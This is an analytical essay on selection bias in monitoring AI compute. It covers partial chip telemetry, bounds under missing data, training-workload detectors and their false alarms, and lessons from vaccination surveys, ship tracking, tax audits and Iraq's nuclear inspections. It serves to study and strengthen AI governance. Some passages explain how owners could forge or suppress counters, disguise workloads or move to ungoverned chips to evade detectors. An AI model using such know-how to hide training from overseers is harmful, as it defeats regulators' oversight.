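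The smallest survey was the most accurate, with 95% confidence intervals that contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. Delphi–Facebook's intervals were far from that figure and too narrow to be visible on the paper's chart. In April 2021 the effective size of its weekly sample was below 10. A correlation of only about 0.01 was enough to reduce the sample that far, because a quarter of a million people are roughly 0.1% of American adults, and at such low coverage the middle factor in Meng's equation is about 32, compared with 0.33 in the chip example.

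Adjusting for known traits did not make the large surveys accurate. Household Pulse weighted its answers by education and race, among other things, and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May. Politics and rural residence may explain some of the remaining error, but neither large survey recorded its respondents' party or weighted its answers by where they lived within a state. Smaller surveys were not always accurate either. Of three other small-to-medium surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked, two also missed the official figure.

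In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Delphi–Facebook survey, objected to an earlier draft of the paper. They accept that their survey overestimated vaccination, but point out that they designed it to detect changes and local outbreaks, not to measure a national level. They calculate that it ranked states by vaccination rate as well as a random sample of nearly 4,000 people would have on one of its worst days, and as well as a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. They also argue that some of the error may have come from how people answered. Axios–Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine and offered "Yes, I have" as an answer, which may have made it easier for unvaccinated people to be honest.

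The objection that an effective sample size applies to one question, not to a whole dataset, seems right but limited. Telemetry that is useless for estimating the world's total of undeclared training might still show which governed data centres are busiest. But a treaty inspectorate would want to know the total, which is the kind of question the large surveys got wrong. The selection problem could also be worse for telemetry, because operators may deliberately hide undeclared training, whereas people who skipped the Facebook survey were not trying to conceal their vaccination status from the CDC.

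### Bounds that need no assumption about the missing chips

Without a benchmark like the CDC's, a regulator can still ask what range of answers the data permit. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, do this by splitting the true average into two parts:

true share = f × share among reporting chips + (1 − f) × share among silent chips

The regulator knows every quantity except the share of non-reporting chips that are risky, which must lie between 0 and 1. If none of them are risky, the share among all chips is 0.9 × 0.022%, or 0.02%. If all of them are, it is 10.02%. This range is 10 percentage points wide, which equals the share of chips that do not report. Collecting more data from the chips that already report does not narrow it.

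Horowitz and Manski applied the method to a survey that tried to follow 6,812 young Americans. By 1991 it had employment data for 5,556 of them, of whom 78% had jobs. Because the missing 18% could all have been working or all out of work, the employment rate could lie anywhere from about 64% to 82%. Chance in drawing the sample added only one or two points of uncertainty at either end, far less than the missing people did, even though the survey had a higher response rate than most polls get.

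A range from 0.02% to 10.02% is correct but not very useful, because its upper end is 100 times the true value. Jiang and Ding (2018) observe in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* that worst-case bounds are often too wide to be informative. To narrow them, the analyst needs more information or an assumption that other people will accept.

*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) used an assumption of that kind to narrow the possible infection rate in Illinois. Only about 0.5% of people there had taken a test by 6 April 2020, so the data alone put almost no limit on how many had caught the virus. But doctors mostly tested people with symptoms, so it was safe to assume that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. With that assumption and a rough range for the accuracy of the tests, the infection rate had to lie between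 0.1% and 51.7%. That range is still enormous, but the assumption ruled out almost half of the possible rates, all at the high end.

For chips, the corresponding assumption runs in the opposite direction, because silent chips are probably at least as risky as reporting ones. Assuming this raises the bottom of the range from 0.02% to 0.022% and leaves the top at 10.02%, so knowing the direction of the selection effect barely narrows the range.

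Lowering the upper bound requires a limit on how much risky work the silent chips could be doing, which physical evidence might supply. If inspectors established that 1.7 million of the 2 million silent chips sit in machines without the fast links that a large training run needs, at most 300,000 could be risky, and the upper bound would fall to 1.52%. An analyst might instead assume that silent chips are no more than 50 times as likely to be risky as reporting ones. That assumption lowers the upper bound to 0.13%, close to the true value, but nothing in the telemetry supports it. The real ratio in the example is 36, so an analyst who assumed a maximum of 20 would have calculated an upper bound of 0.064%, which is below the true value. Estimates of worldwide AI activity need outside information for the same reason.

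### When the telemetry improves and the world does not

Regulators also want to know whether a rule is working, and the natural test is to see whether risky activity falls after the rule takes effect. Suppose that in the first year half of the 20,000 risky chips report. The telemetry then shows a risky share of 10,000 out of 18 million, or 0.056%. The regulator raises the penalties, and in the second year the share is 0.022%, a fall of 60%. At least three different histories could produce those figures, all with coverage unchanged at 90%:

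| | Risky chips that report | Risky chips that do not | Share in the telemetry | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.056% | 0.10% |
| Second year, deterrence | 4,000 | 10,000 | 0.022% | 0.07% |
| Second year, displacement | 4,000 | 16,000 | 0.022% | 0.10% |
| Second year, displacement and growth | 4,000 | 26,000 | 0.022% | 0.15% |

Under deterrence, the users of 6,000 chips gave up their projects. Under displacement, they moved their projects to ungoverned hardware, and the governed chips they left were then used for harmless work. In the last row, undeclared training has grown by half, while the official series shows a fall of more than half.

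Reinhart and Tibshirani defend using biased data to follow trends, provided the bias stays the same or changes only slowly. In the chip example, the share of risky chips in the telemetry equals their true share multiplied by the fraction of them that report, then divided by coverage. If that fraction stays at 20% and coverage at 90%, the bias is constant, and a doubling of the true share doubles the share in the telemetry from 0.022% to 0.044%, although both figures are too low.

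Bradley and colleagues criticize both large vaccination surveys for overstating how fast vaccination was rising, with errors that grew from a few percentage points in January to 14 and 17 in May. Reinhart and Tibshirani reply that such errors grow even when nobody's willingness to answer changes, because there are more vaccinated people to overcount. Meng's correlation, ρ, can also strengthen without a change in behavior. If the true share of risky chips doubled and 80% of them still did not report, ρ would move from −0.074 to about −0.104, even though users were no more evasive. A regulator should therefore not treat a stronger correlation as proof of more evasion.

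The defence works when the monitor and the market are both stable. But a new penalty is meant to change how people with risky workloads behave, and some may respond by moving to silent chips. The bias is therefore most likely to shift suddenly just when the regulator wants to compare figures from before and after the penalty. Vaccination surveys did not have this problem, because answering them carried no penalty.

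To tell deterrence from displacement, a regulator needs evidence that would differ between the two, and most of it has to come from outside the governed chips' telemetry.

- Random inspections of silent chips would be the most direct. In the table, 0.5% of them are risky after deterrence and 0.8% after displacement, so a random 6,000 would contain about 30 risky chips in one case and 48 in the other. Real inspections would need to cover more, because risky chips sit together in clusters and inspectors visit sites, not single chips.
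- Displacement adds buyers to the market for ungoverned hardware, which should push up prices and sales there soon after the penalty rises. This is weaker evidence. Another 6,000 chips would be a small part of a stock of 2 million, and prices also move when a new model comes out or the police break up a smuggling ring.
- Some workloads are too large for any ungoverned cluster. If these become rarer on governed chips, their owners must have given them up, shrunk them or disguised them. A fall only among mid-sized projects, which have somewhere else to go, would point towards displacement, though mid-sized projects might also be easier to deter.
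- A rule that starts in one country a year before its neighbours allows a comparison. Under displacement, the fall in the first country should come with a rise in ungoverned computing at home or next door.

Finding a new model that no declared training run can account for would show that someone trained it secretly. Failing to find such a model would be much weaker evidence that no secret training took place, because the developer may be keeping the model private.

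### Why the last few per cent matter

If coverage rises, the silent chips can hide less. But the chips that join the system last may not be the ones that matter. Suppose the regulator brings more of the 20 million chips into the system and every chip it adds is doing harmless work, while the same 16,000 risky chips stay out:

| Coverage | Silent chips | Risky share of silent chips | Share in the telemetry | Highest possible true share |
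|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,000,000 | 0.8% | 0.022% | 10.02% |
| 99% | 200,000 | 8% | 0.020% | 1.02% |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 80% | 0.020% | 0.12% |

The telemetry becomes slightly less accurate as coverage rises, because the new harmless reports dilute the 4,000 risky ones. Raising coverage from 90% to 99% reduces the effective sample size from about 1,650 to 1,570. In Meng's equation, the correlation strengthens to about −0.25, which cancels the benefit of the extra data.

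This seems to conflict with the common intuition that a sample of 99% of a population gives estimates with almost no error, even if the sampling is somewhat biased. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, also sets out this intuition. It is correct in percentage points, because at 99% coverage the estimate cannot be wrong by much more than one point. That accuracy would be excellent for a vaccination rate of 60%, but it allows an error ten times as large as a risky share of 0.1%.

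Higher coverage gives the regulator a lower ceiling on risky activity. In a second example from their employment survey, Horowitz and Manski calculate that getting answers from half of the 1,256 missing people would narrow the possible range for the unemployment rate from 21 percentage points to 12. Interviewing any number of additional people at the old response rate would not narrow it. Similarly, getting a million silent chips to report lowers the ceiling by five percentage points, while selling ten million new chips, a tenth of them silent, leaves it almost unchanged.

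Higher coverage also makes inspections more productive. At 90% coverage, an inspector who picks silent chips at random finds one risky chip in every 125. At 99% it is about one in 12, and at 99.9% it is four in five. But there are 16,000 risky chips at each of these levels, and if they belong to one owner and sit on one network, they could support a substantial training run.

The table assumes that none of the 16,000 risky chips is ever replaced by a governed one, which is probably too pessimistic. As ungoverned hardware becomes scarcer, its price should rise, and some users will drop their projects or risk using governed chips. If governed chips replaced 6,000 of the risky ones as coverage reached 99%, the share in the telemetry would rise from 0.022% to 0.051%. To a minister reading that figure, undeclared training would appear to have more than doubled in a year because the regulator could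 see far more of it, although the true amount had not changed.

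## What workload detectors learn from governed chips

In the examples so far, the regulator recognises every risky chip that reports. In practice, software has to infer from the telemetry whether a chip is training a model. The most accurate detectors learn to do this from programs whose type is already known. Researchers run these programs, record the readings, and have the software search for patterns that distinguish training from other workloads.

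Selection therefore affects both the regulator's readings, which come only from governed chips, and the detector's training data, which come only from work that somebody was willing to run, record and label. A developer with a secret training run contributes no data to either set.

Good examples are hard to get even from honest developers. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher who builds such detectors, says that frontier labs probably won't label their realistically sized runs, and that the individual researchers who would label theirs have only small ones. The post suggests starting with publicly funded clusters, such as Switzerland's Alps, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. The researcher concedes that a voluntary scheme would reveal "exactly the parties nobody is worried about".

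### From readings to a label

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a detector from nine counters that Nvidia chips already provide. Once a second, it records how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic into and out of the chip. It splits these readings into 30-second windows and calculates 166 figures for each, such as the average power and how regularly it rises and falls. A random forest, which combines the outputs of 400 decision trees, uses these figures to estimate the probability that the chip is training a model. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, the detector labels the window "training".

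The method works because training takes more computation than running a finished model, which is called inference. Inference needs only a forward pass, in which data move through the model to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. No single measurement reliably separates the two, though patterns over time proved more useful. When Rahman and Tajdari compared arithmetic with memory traffic on an H100, 101 of 286 non-training set-ups fell within the range typical of training.

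The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, including language-model training, image generation, physics simulation and cryptocurrency mining. The detector labelled 98.2% of telemetry windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the others as training (its false-positive rate). Deliberately disguising a workload lowers a detector's accuracy.

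These results are strong, but they come from a small and tidy set of examples. No run used more than eight chips, and the runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total, which a cluster of 10,000 chips uses in 42 seconds. The examples also leave out data processing and inference for many users at once, both common in commercial data centres. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) raised a similar concern that, for earlier detectors, researchers had mostly run the labelled jobs themselves, with more standardised software and fewer types of hardware than a cloud company has.

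The meaning of "training" is changing too. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that succeed. Generating the answers is inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports measurements in which this took 49% to 58% of the time in each training step. According to *SortedRL* (2026), it can use 70% of the computing resources when answers are long, and one round can take 15 to 20 minutes for a model with 32 billion parameters. A 30-second window from such a run could therefore contain only inference, and a detector that labeled it "inference" would describe the chip's activity correctly but miss that it was part of a training run. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among their training runs.

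### Chips the detector has not seen

Rahman and Tajdari checked whether detectors work on unfamiliar hardware by training a separate detector on each GPU model and testing it on the others. Detectors trained on one data-centre chip and tested on another were consistently more than 90% accurate. Detectors trained on consumer cards often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, which is worse than chance.

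Training on a variety of chips helped a great deal. Each of nine chip models was held out in turn, and the detector was trained on the other eight. It scored 100% on eight of the held-out models and at least 99.4% on Nvidia's B200. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a regulator could use one detector everywhere, even on chip models it had never sampled.

That conclusion may be too optimistic. Most of the nine chip models have a close relative among the other eight, and the test apparently changed the chip but not the programs. On a laptop card, the detector scored 95.1% when trained on different programs from the same card, and 100% when trained on the other eight models. The larger training set may explain part of the improvement, but the training data may also have included the programs used in the test. A hidden run on ungoverned hardware could involve both an unfamiliar chip and unfamiliar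 software.

All nine models came from Nvidia, so the study provides no direct evidence about chips from Huawei or any other maker. A regulator also could not simply feed another maker's readings into the same detector. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, ran training jobs on five Nvidia GPUs and one from AMD. Average utilisation on the Nvidia chips rose from 40–55% to about 90% as each chip processed more examples at once, but it stayed at 100% on the AMD chip because AMD's counter records only whether the chip is active. Power also rose more slowly on the AMD chip, by 1.2 watts for each extra percentage point of the chip's theoretical top speed, compared with 4.5 watts on Nvidia's A100.

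Readings can change even on a chip that is never moved. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), which tested 70 GPUs, found that the period over which Nvidia's software averages a power reading differs between GPU generations and can change with a software update.

### Measuring power from outside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the readings are genuine. But software under the owner's control reads the counters, and someone with full control of a server can reset, forge or suppress them, as Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*.

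Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured one Nvidia H200 from outside the chip, using a probe clamped around its power cables to sample the current about ten million times a second. Their software used 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, to tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. Its training data did not include the language models it was tested on.

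An auditor could own such a probe, so the chip's owner could not alter its readings through software. But auditors would need physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip and say they have not yet established whether the method works on others. Their inference examples processed a block of text in one pass instead of generating an answer word by word, as a chatbot does, so the 97% figure doesn't cover one of the most common jobs in a data centre.

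Monfared and colleagues tried another approach for cases where neither the chip nor its server is trustworthy. They sent the chip a calculation and timed the answer. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy but doesn't show what it is running.

The outside probe addresses false records but not missing ones, because auditors can attach it only to chips they know about and can reach. In the earlier example, 4,000 of 20,000 risky chips report. A detector with 98.9% recall would recognise about 3,956 of those 4,000. A perfect detector would recognise the other 44, but the remaining 16,000 risky chips would still send no readings.

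### Why most alarms are false

Suppose developers declare that a million jobs over a year are not training, but 100 of them are. If Rahman and Tajdari's rates apply to whole jobs, the detector finds 99 of the 100. It also flags 3.06% of the other 999,900, or about 30,600 jobs, so only one flag in 310 is correct.

In the study, 97.4% of the windows labelled "training" really were training. The share is different here because 62% of the study's runs were training, compared with 0.01% of these jobs. Computer security has long had the same problem. As *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) recounts, Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that a detector for rare break-ins needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. More than twenty years later, most such detectors still had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred.

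*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends considering how much work false alarms create. If checking each flag took an hour, 30,600 flags would occupy about 17 people for a year. The Congressional Budget Office expects the whole Chip Security Act to need ten people.

The table shows two ways to improve matters, assuming that the detector still finds 99 hidden runs:

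| Jobs checked | False-positive rate | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 3.06% | 30,600 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| The 1,000 largest | 3.06% | 28 | 78% |

A regulator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but would then miss more training. Checking only large jobs looks more promising if the rule concerns only large runs. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes two clusters where pretraining, the main first stage of training, took most of the GPU time. It made up 0.9% of jobs and 69.5% of GPU time on one cluster, and 3.2% of jobs and 94% of GPU time on the other. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, also found that a few large jobs took most of the time on an 800-GPU cluster in Japan. But as that project moved from initial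 training to refinement, it spent more of its time on mid-sized jobs, which a filter for the largest jobs would miss. The last row of the table is also based on the assumption that all 100 hidden runs are among the 1,000 largest jobs.

The 3.06% false-positive rate is for 30-second windows, and the rate for whole jobs could be much lower or higher. An hour-long job contains 120 windows. If errors were independent across windows, flagging a job for one suspicious window would wrongly flag 98% of harmless hour-long jobs, while requiring most windows to look like training would wrongly flag almost none. Errors are probably not independent, because a program that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next.

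Rahman and Tajdari also report a perfect score on new runs of ordinary work when the detector had been trained on data from the same chip model. But their collection has only 537 non-training runs. Even with no mistakes on those runs, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million non-training jobs would produce about 5,600 false alarms, assuming those jobs resemble the 537.

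### Training is not the same as breaking a rule

Suppose two developers train the same model with the same software on the same kind of chips, and only one has declared its run. The nine counters would show the same pattern for both, so a regulator has to compare the detector's label with a list of declarations or licences to learn which run breaks the rule.

How useful the label is depends on the rule. *Summary* (2026), from MIRI, the research institute where Rahman works, describes an agreement that restricts training but leaves physics simulations, graphics and inference alone. Under such an agreement, "training" is at least the right category to look for, although small runs might still be legal. Under an export control, inference can break the rule as easily as training. If a rule forbids using finished models for cyberattacks, the label "inference" covers both the attack and much harmless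 work.

More detailed labels would help, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open question whether telemetry can reliably show that a training run exceeds a computing threshold or that an inference job involves malicious cyberactivity. Any such method would also have to keep up with changes in hardware, software and algorithms.

### Using governed thresholds on other hardware

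A regulator may want to use its detector on a seized server, a data centre under inspection or a foreign chip. Some detectors learn what normal telemetry looks like, rather than what training looks like, and raise an alarm when readings differ too much from normal. If such a detector learned from last year's telemetry from governed chips, a chip that is older or from a different maker can set off the alarm as easily as a secret training run.

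Engineers who monitor cloud services for faults already have this problem. In *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets*, Islam and Miranskyy (2026) tested five detectors on four collections of telemetry, using only past data to set the alarm thresholds. In one collection, some applications' readings drifted so far from the earlier pattern that they looked abnormal even when nothing was wrong. *Seeing is believing* (2025) argues that learning what healthy telemetry looks like may work on a cluster of identical machines but leads to false alarms in a cloud, where the hardware varies.

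On ungoverned hardware, a detector could raise false alarms or miss forbidden workloads. An alarm set at 90% utilisation would presumably go off whenever an AMD chip of the kind Enskat and Wiesner tested was busy. An alarm triggered by a large rise in power would stay silent on Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card that drew about 64 watts when idle and has a limit of 72. A clean result from an unfamiliar chip is therefore weak evidence that its owner is doing nothing forbidden.

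This matters because a good detector would be more useful on ungoverned hardware than on governed chips. In the earlier example of 1,080 workloads on ungoverned hardware, 80 are risky. If all the risky workloads are training, none of the harmless ones are, and the detector works as well as in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, it finds 79 of the risky workloads and raises 31 false alarms, so 72% of its flags are correct. If unfamiliar hardware cuts its recall to 60% and raises its false-positive rate to 30%, it finds 48 and raises 300 false alarms, so only 14% of its flags are correct. The regulator would not learn of this decline from governed chips, where the detector would perform as well as before.

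Seized hardware can partly fix this problem. Enskat and Wiesner found that their method of predicting power needs to be calibrated only once for each new chip. They ran up to 126 combinations of model and settings on each of their chips. An agency with a seized Huawei server could similarly run known programs on it and set new thresholds. The agency would still lack examples of what the server's owner had been running, unless investigators recovered the code. And if it retrained its detector only on the secret runs it had caught, the new examples would mostly resemble runs it could already detect.

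## Fishing, tax and nuclear monitoring: what the unreported part turned out to hold

Without workload reports from AI chips, evidence about selection has to come from older monitoring systems, and three are especially useful. Ships broadcast their positions, taxpayers declare their income, and governments declare their nuclear material. In each case, somebody later took measurements independently of the reports.

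### Ships missing from the tracking maps

Many ships carry a transmitter for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their identity, position, course and speed. The signals are meant to prevent collisions, but satellites also pick them up, and researchers use them to map fishing around the world. Whether a vessel must carry a transmitter depends on its country, size and activity.

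*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compared these signals with satellite radar images from 2017 to 2021. Radar works at night and through cloud, and it detects metal ships whether or not they broadcast their position. Software picked out bright points against the sea, estimated each vessel's length, and searched for a matching AIS position. The images covered just over 15% of the ocean, mainly coastal waters, where more than three-quarters of industrial activity takes place. Public tracking missed 72% to 76% of the industrial fishing vessels and 21% to 30% of other vessels, such as tankers and passenger ships.

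The missing vessels had distorted the map of global fishing. In AIS data, Europe and Asia seem to do about the same amount of fishing, but 70% of the fishing vessels that radar detected were in Asia. AIS data also showed more than ten times as many fishing hours in the Mediterranean waters of European countries as in those of African countries, though radar detected similar numbers of fishing vessels in both. Much of this error probably comes from regional differences in rules and satellite reception, which analysts can correct for once they know how many vessels in each region broadcast.

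The radar count includes more than 95% of vessels over 50 metres long and around 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres, but misses most vessels under 15 metres. Small vessels are less likely to carry AIS, so the true untracked share is probably higher.

Radar also doesn't show whether a ship is fishing. A second program inferred this from the ship's length and surroundings, such as water depth and distance to port. It was trained on vessels that broadcast AIS and was about 90% accurate on test examples from the same source. As with workload detectors, that accuracy may not carry over to vessels that don't report. Paolo and colleagues expect it to mistake some fishing vessels for other ships in places such as Southeast Asia, where few vessels appear in public tracking.

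### Evaders and vessels with no duty to report

A vessel can be missing from public tracking because no law requires it to broadcast, because satellites receive its signal poorly, or because the crew has switched the transmitter off. The radar image looks the same in all three cases.

Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, searched 3.7 billion AIS messages from fishing vessels for gaps where crews had probably switched off their transponders on purpose. They found more than 55,000 such gaps between 2017 and 2019 in waters over 50 nautical miles from shore. More than 40% of the vessels there had at least one, but the gaps hid only 3% to 6% of the vessels' time.

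That figure is not directly comparable with the 72% to 76% from radar, because it is a share of the hours of vessels that have AIS, far out at sea, while the radar figure is a share of all detected fishing vessels, mostly near the coast. Still, the difference suggests that deliberate switching off explains only a small part of the untracked fleet. Similarly, *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes 11% to 16% of the unseen fishing activity in that region to crews that had switched off AIS, and most of the rest to technical problems such as poor satellite coverage.

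Many vessels on the open ocean never broadcast, and their share varies a lot by region. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* that these vessels accounted for about 35% of longline fishing north of Madagascar but only 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

A crew that switches off its transponder may still be obeying the law. American trawlers near Alaska do it often, although the US government still tracks them through a separate system that they cannot legally disable. Welch and colleagues think the trawlers are hiding good fishing grounds from competitors, much as a drug company might want to hide its computing from rivals. Some tuna boats switch off in waters with many pirates. Other gaps look worse, such as those of the *Oyang 77*, which switched off nine times beside Argentina's waters before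 the coast guard caught it and the authorities charged it with fishing illegally inside them.

Paolo and colleagues note that the largest recent cases of illegal fishing and forced labour involved fleets that mostly did not use AIS. They also found that from 2017 to 2019 the densest fishing in the world was off the western side of the Korean Peninsula, where most of the vessels were untracked. Fishing there peaked each May, during China's ban on fishing in its own waters, and fell by 85% when North Korea closed its borders in the pandemic. The timing suggests that the ban moved some fishing to places where public tracking showed little, though radar cannot identify whose boats they were.

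### Inside protected areas

*Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing in coastal marine protected areas* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025) reports industrial fishing vessels in 47% of the coastal protected areas studied between 2022 and 2024. About 67% of the detections did not match a public signal. *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* (Seguin and Mouillot) reports that the unmatched share was about the same in unprotected waters. If crews mainly went silent to break rules, the share should be higher where the rules are stricter.

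The share did rise to 80% in the category of protected area with the strictest aims. That is weak evidence of evasion, because those areas may also differ in reception or in which fleets work nearby. Untracked vessels also appeared in protected areas of the European Union, which requires AIS on fishing vessels longer than 15 metres, so some of those crews may have been breaking the reporting rule.

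Including the untracked vessels raised estimated fishing effort in protected areas by 28%. If each untracked detection had represented as much fishing as a tracked one, the estimate would have tripled. The share of vessels that are untracked can therefore be a poor guide to how much activity is missing.

Raynor, Orofino and colleagues (2025), in *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*, looked only at areas that ban industrial fishing. AIS data had shown little fishing there, but they had missed almost 90% of the fishing vessels that radar detected, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing*. Even so, radar found only one vessel per 20,000 square kilometres on average, a ninth of the density in unprotected waters. It would therefore have been right to conclude from AIS that there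 was little fishing, but nobody could have confirmed this without the radar.

Raynor's team could not tell whether the bans were working or governments had chosen places where few crews wanted to fish. Seguin and colleagues found that a protected area's size and remoteness explained the presence of fishing vessels better than its official category of protection did. A regulator who established that a country had no secret training runs would likewise have to work out whether the rule had deterred anyone.

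The main change so far is that maps of fishing can now include vessels that don't broadcast, since Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit whose researchers led the radar study, publishes the detections for free. Seguin and Mouillot also want AIS to be used more widely.

### Income that nobody else reports

American taxpayers declare their own income, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also gets reports of much of it from others. Employers withhold tax from wages and report the wages to the IRS, but a customer who pays a plumber in cash usually reports nothing.

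Taxpayers report wages with 99% accuracy, according to the IRS's former data chief, Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. They misreport about 55% of income that third parties report little or nothing about, such as some income from farms, rents and one-person businesses. That is about 55 times the rate for wages. An earlier example assumed that silent chips are at most 50 times as likely to be risky as reporting ones, and even that limit might be too low.

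Selection explains only part of the difference in tax. Some people may choose cash work because it is easier to hide. But the same person may accurately report wages from a weekday job and leave out income from weekend repairs, since lying about the wages would be pointless. In that case, the reporting changes what people do rather than who is monitored.

Business income is also harder to calculate. Audits for 2014 and 2015 found that about 65% of people with one-person businesses had underreported that income, by an average of $13,500, while 7.5% had overreported it, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024). The IRS cannot clearly separate deliberate evasion from mistakes.

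The tax gap is the tax that people and companies owed but did not pay voluntarily and on time. The official estimate of the whole gap for 2022 is $696 billion, or about 15% of the tax owed. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) explains that most of this figure comes from applying older compliance rates, largely from 2014 to 2016, to newer tax returns, so it can't show whether people have become more or less honest since then. An update was due in autumn 2025, but the 2022 estimate was still the latest on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. The $606 billion in that title excludes about $90 billion that the IRS expects to collect eventually.

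### Why random audits find what targeted audits miss

The IRS chooses its ordinary audits by risk. Suppose a country has a million tax returns, of which 100,000 are wrong. A program flags 20,000 returns as suspicious, and 15,000 of those are wrong. If auditors check 1,000 flagged returns, they will find about 750 wrong ones. This is a good way to recover money, but the 75% error rate among flagged returns is far higher than the 10% rate among all returns.

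Auditors who check only flagged returns also never learn about the other 85,000 wrong ones, some of which may involve a trick that nobody designed the program to recognise. If the auditors instead check 1,000 returns at random, they will find about 100 wrong ones, which gives a good estimate of the true rate of 10%. The program will not have flagged about 85 of these, so the agency also learns how much its program misses and can look for what those returns have in common.

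Targeted audits pick out suspicious cases, so they make the population look worse than it is. Telemetry from governed chips probably has the opposite bias because risky users leave. A random sample avoids both errors if the agency draws it from a list that includes everyone.

The IRS runs random audits through its National Research Program, whose sample has shrunk from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to a planned 4,000 a year. For 2014 to 2016, examiners found individual underreporting that cost $145 billion a year in tax. To allow for what they had missed, the IRS compared examiners who worked on similar kinds of income, estimated what the best examiner would have found in every case, and raised the estimate to $278 billion.

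If even the best examiner doesn't recognise a scheme, the adjusted estimate leaves it out too. In a pilot, the IRS asked specialists in very wealthy taxpayers to review returns with incomes above $30 million. GAO reports that the specialists generally identified different potential problems than the research program's usual examiners did. Similarly, an inspector who picked AI chips at random but used a poor workload detector would miss the workloads it failed to recognise.

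Small random samples are also likely to miss rare, large violations. The IRS warns that its sample may not include any of the few very rich people who evade very large amounts of tax. This matters for chips because one company with one hidden cluster could account for all the secret training in a country.

People who don't file a return are not in the sample. The IRS estimates their part of the gap separately, at $63 billion for 2022, using documents that others have filed about them. It has no reliable method for companies that don't file, and it mostly leaves out income from crime. In *Tax Fraud* (2026), GAO tries to include the hidden economy and estimates that fraud costs the federal government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year. The upper figure is more than two and a half times the lower one, even though decades of audits were available.

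These estimates have helped make the case for new reporting duties. In 2020, GAO recommended more reporting of cryptocurrency transactions, and Congress later passed a law requiring third parties to report on digital assets. For chips, the third party could be a cloud company or an electricity supplier.

### Iraq's declared and undeclared nuclear work

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nobody has diverted it to weapons. In the 1980s the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared material, which included highly enriched uranium fuel for two research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad.

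Iraq was also running a secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb, partly at Tuwaitha itself. Inspectors could correctly report that the declared fuel was in place while learning nothing about the undeclared programme nearby. Newspapers had speculated about secret work for years, but according to an IAEA account from 1992, no hard information was available, and the little additional information came from national governments.

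Inspectors discovered the programme after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the United Nations Security Council gave them much wider access than usual. During the second inspection, Iraqi officials removed equipment after the chief inspector had told them to leave everything in place. The IAEA reported that year that photographs of the equipment helped the team conclude that Iraq was secretly enriching uranium by electromagnetic isotope separation. This method uses large magnets to separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones.

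Until October 1991, Iraq denied that it had worked on weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Iraq released much more information after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, a general who had overseen its weapons programmes, left the country. By then, inspectors with extraordinary powers had been working in Iraq for four years.

This gap is hard to express as a percentage, because Iraq could have declared almost all of its nuclear material by weight and still left out the part that mattered most.

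South Africa built nuclear explosive devices in the 1980s, secretly dismantled them by 1991, and declared them in 1993, according to SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute. An inspectorate that begins work today may likewise have to ask what a country did before monitoring began.

### From correctness to completeness

In Iraq, inspectors checked that the government's declarations were true (correctness) but missed what it had left out (completeness). After several such cases, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2021), the IAEA's governing board recognised that the agency had a duty to check both under its existing agreements.

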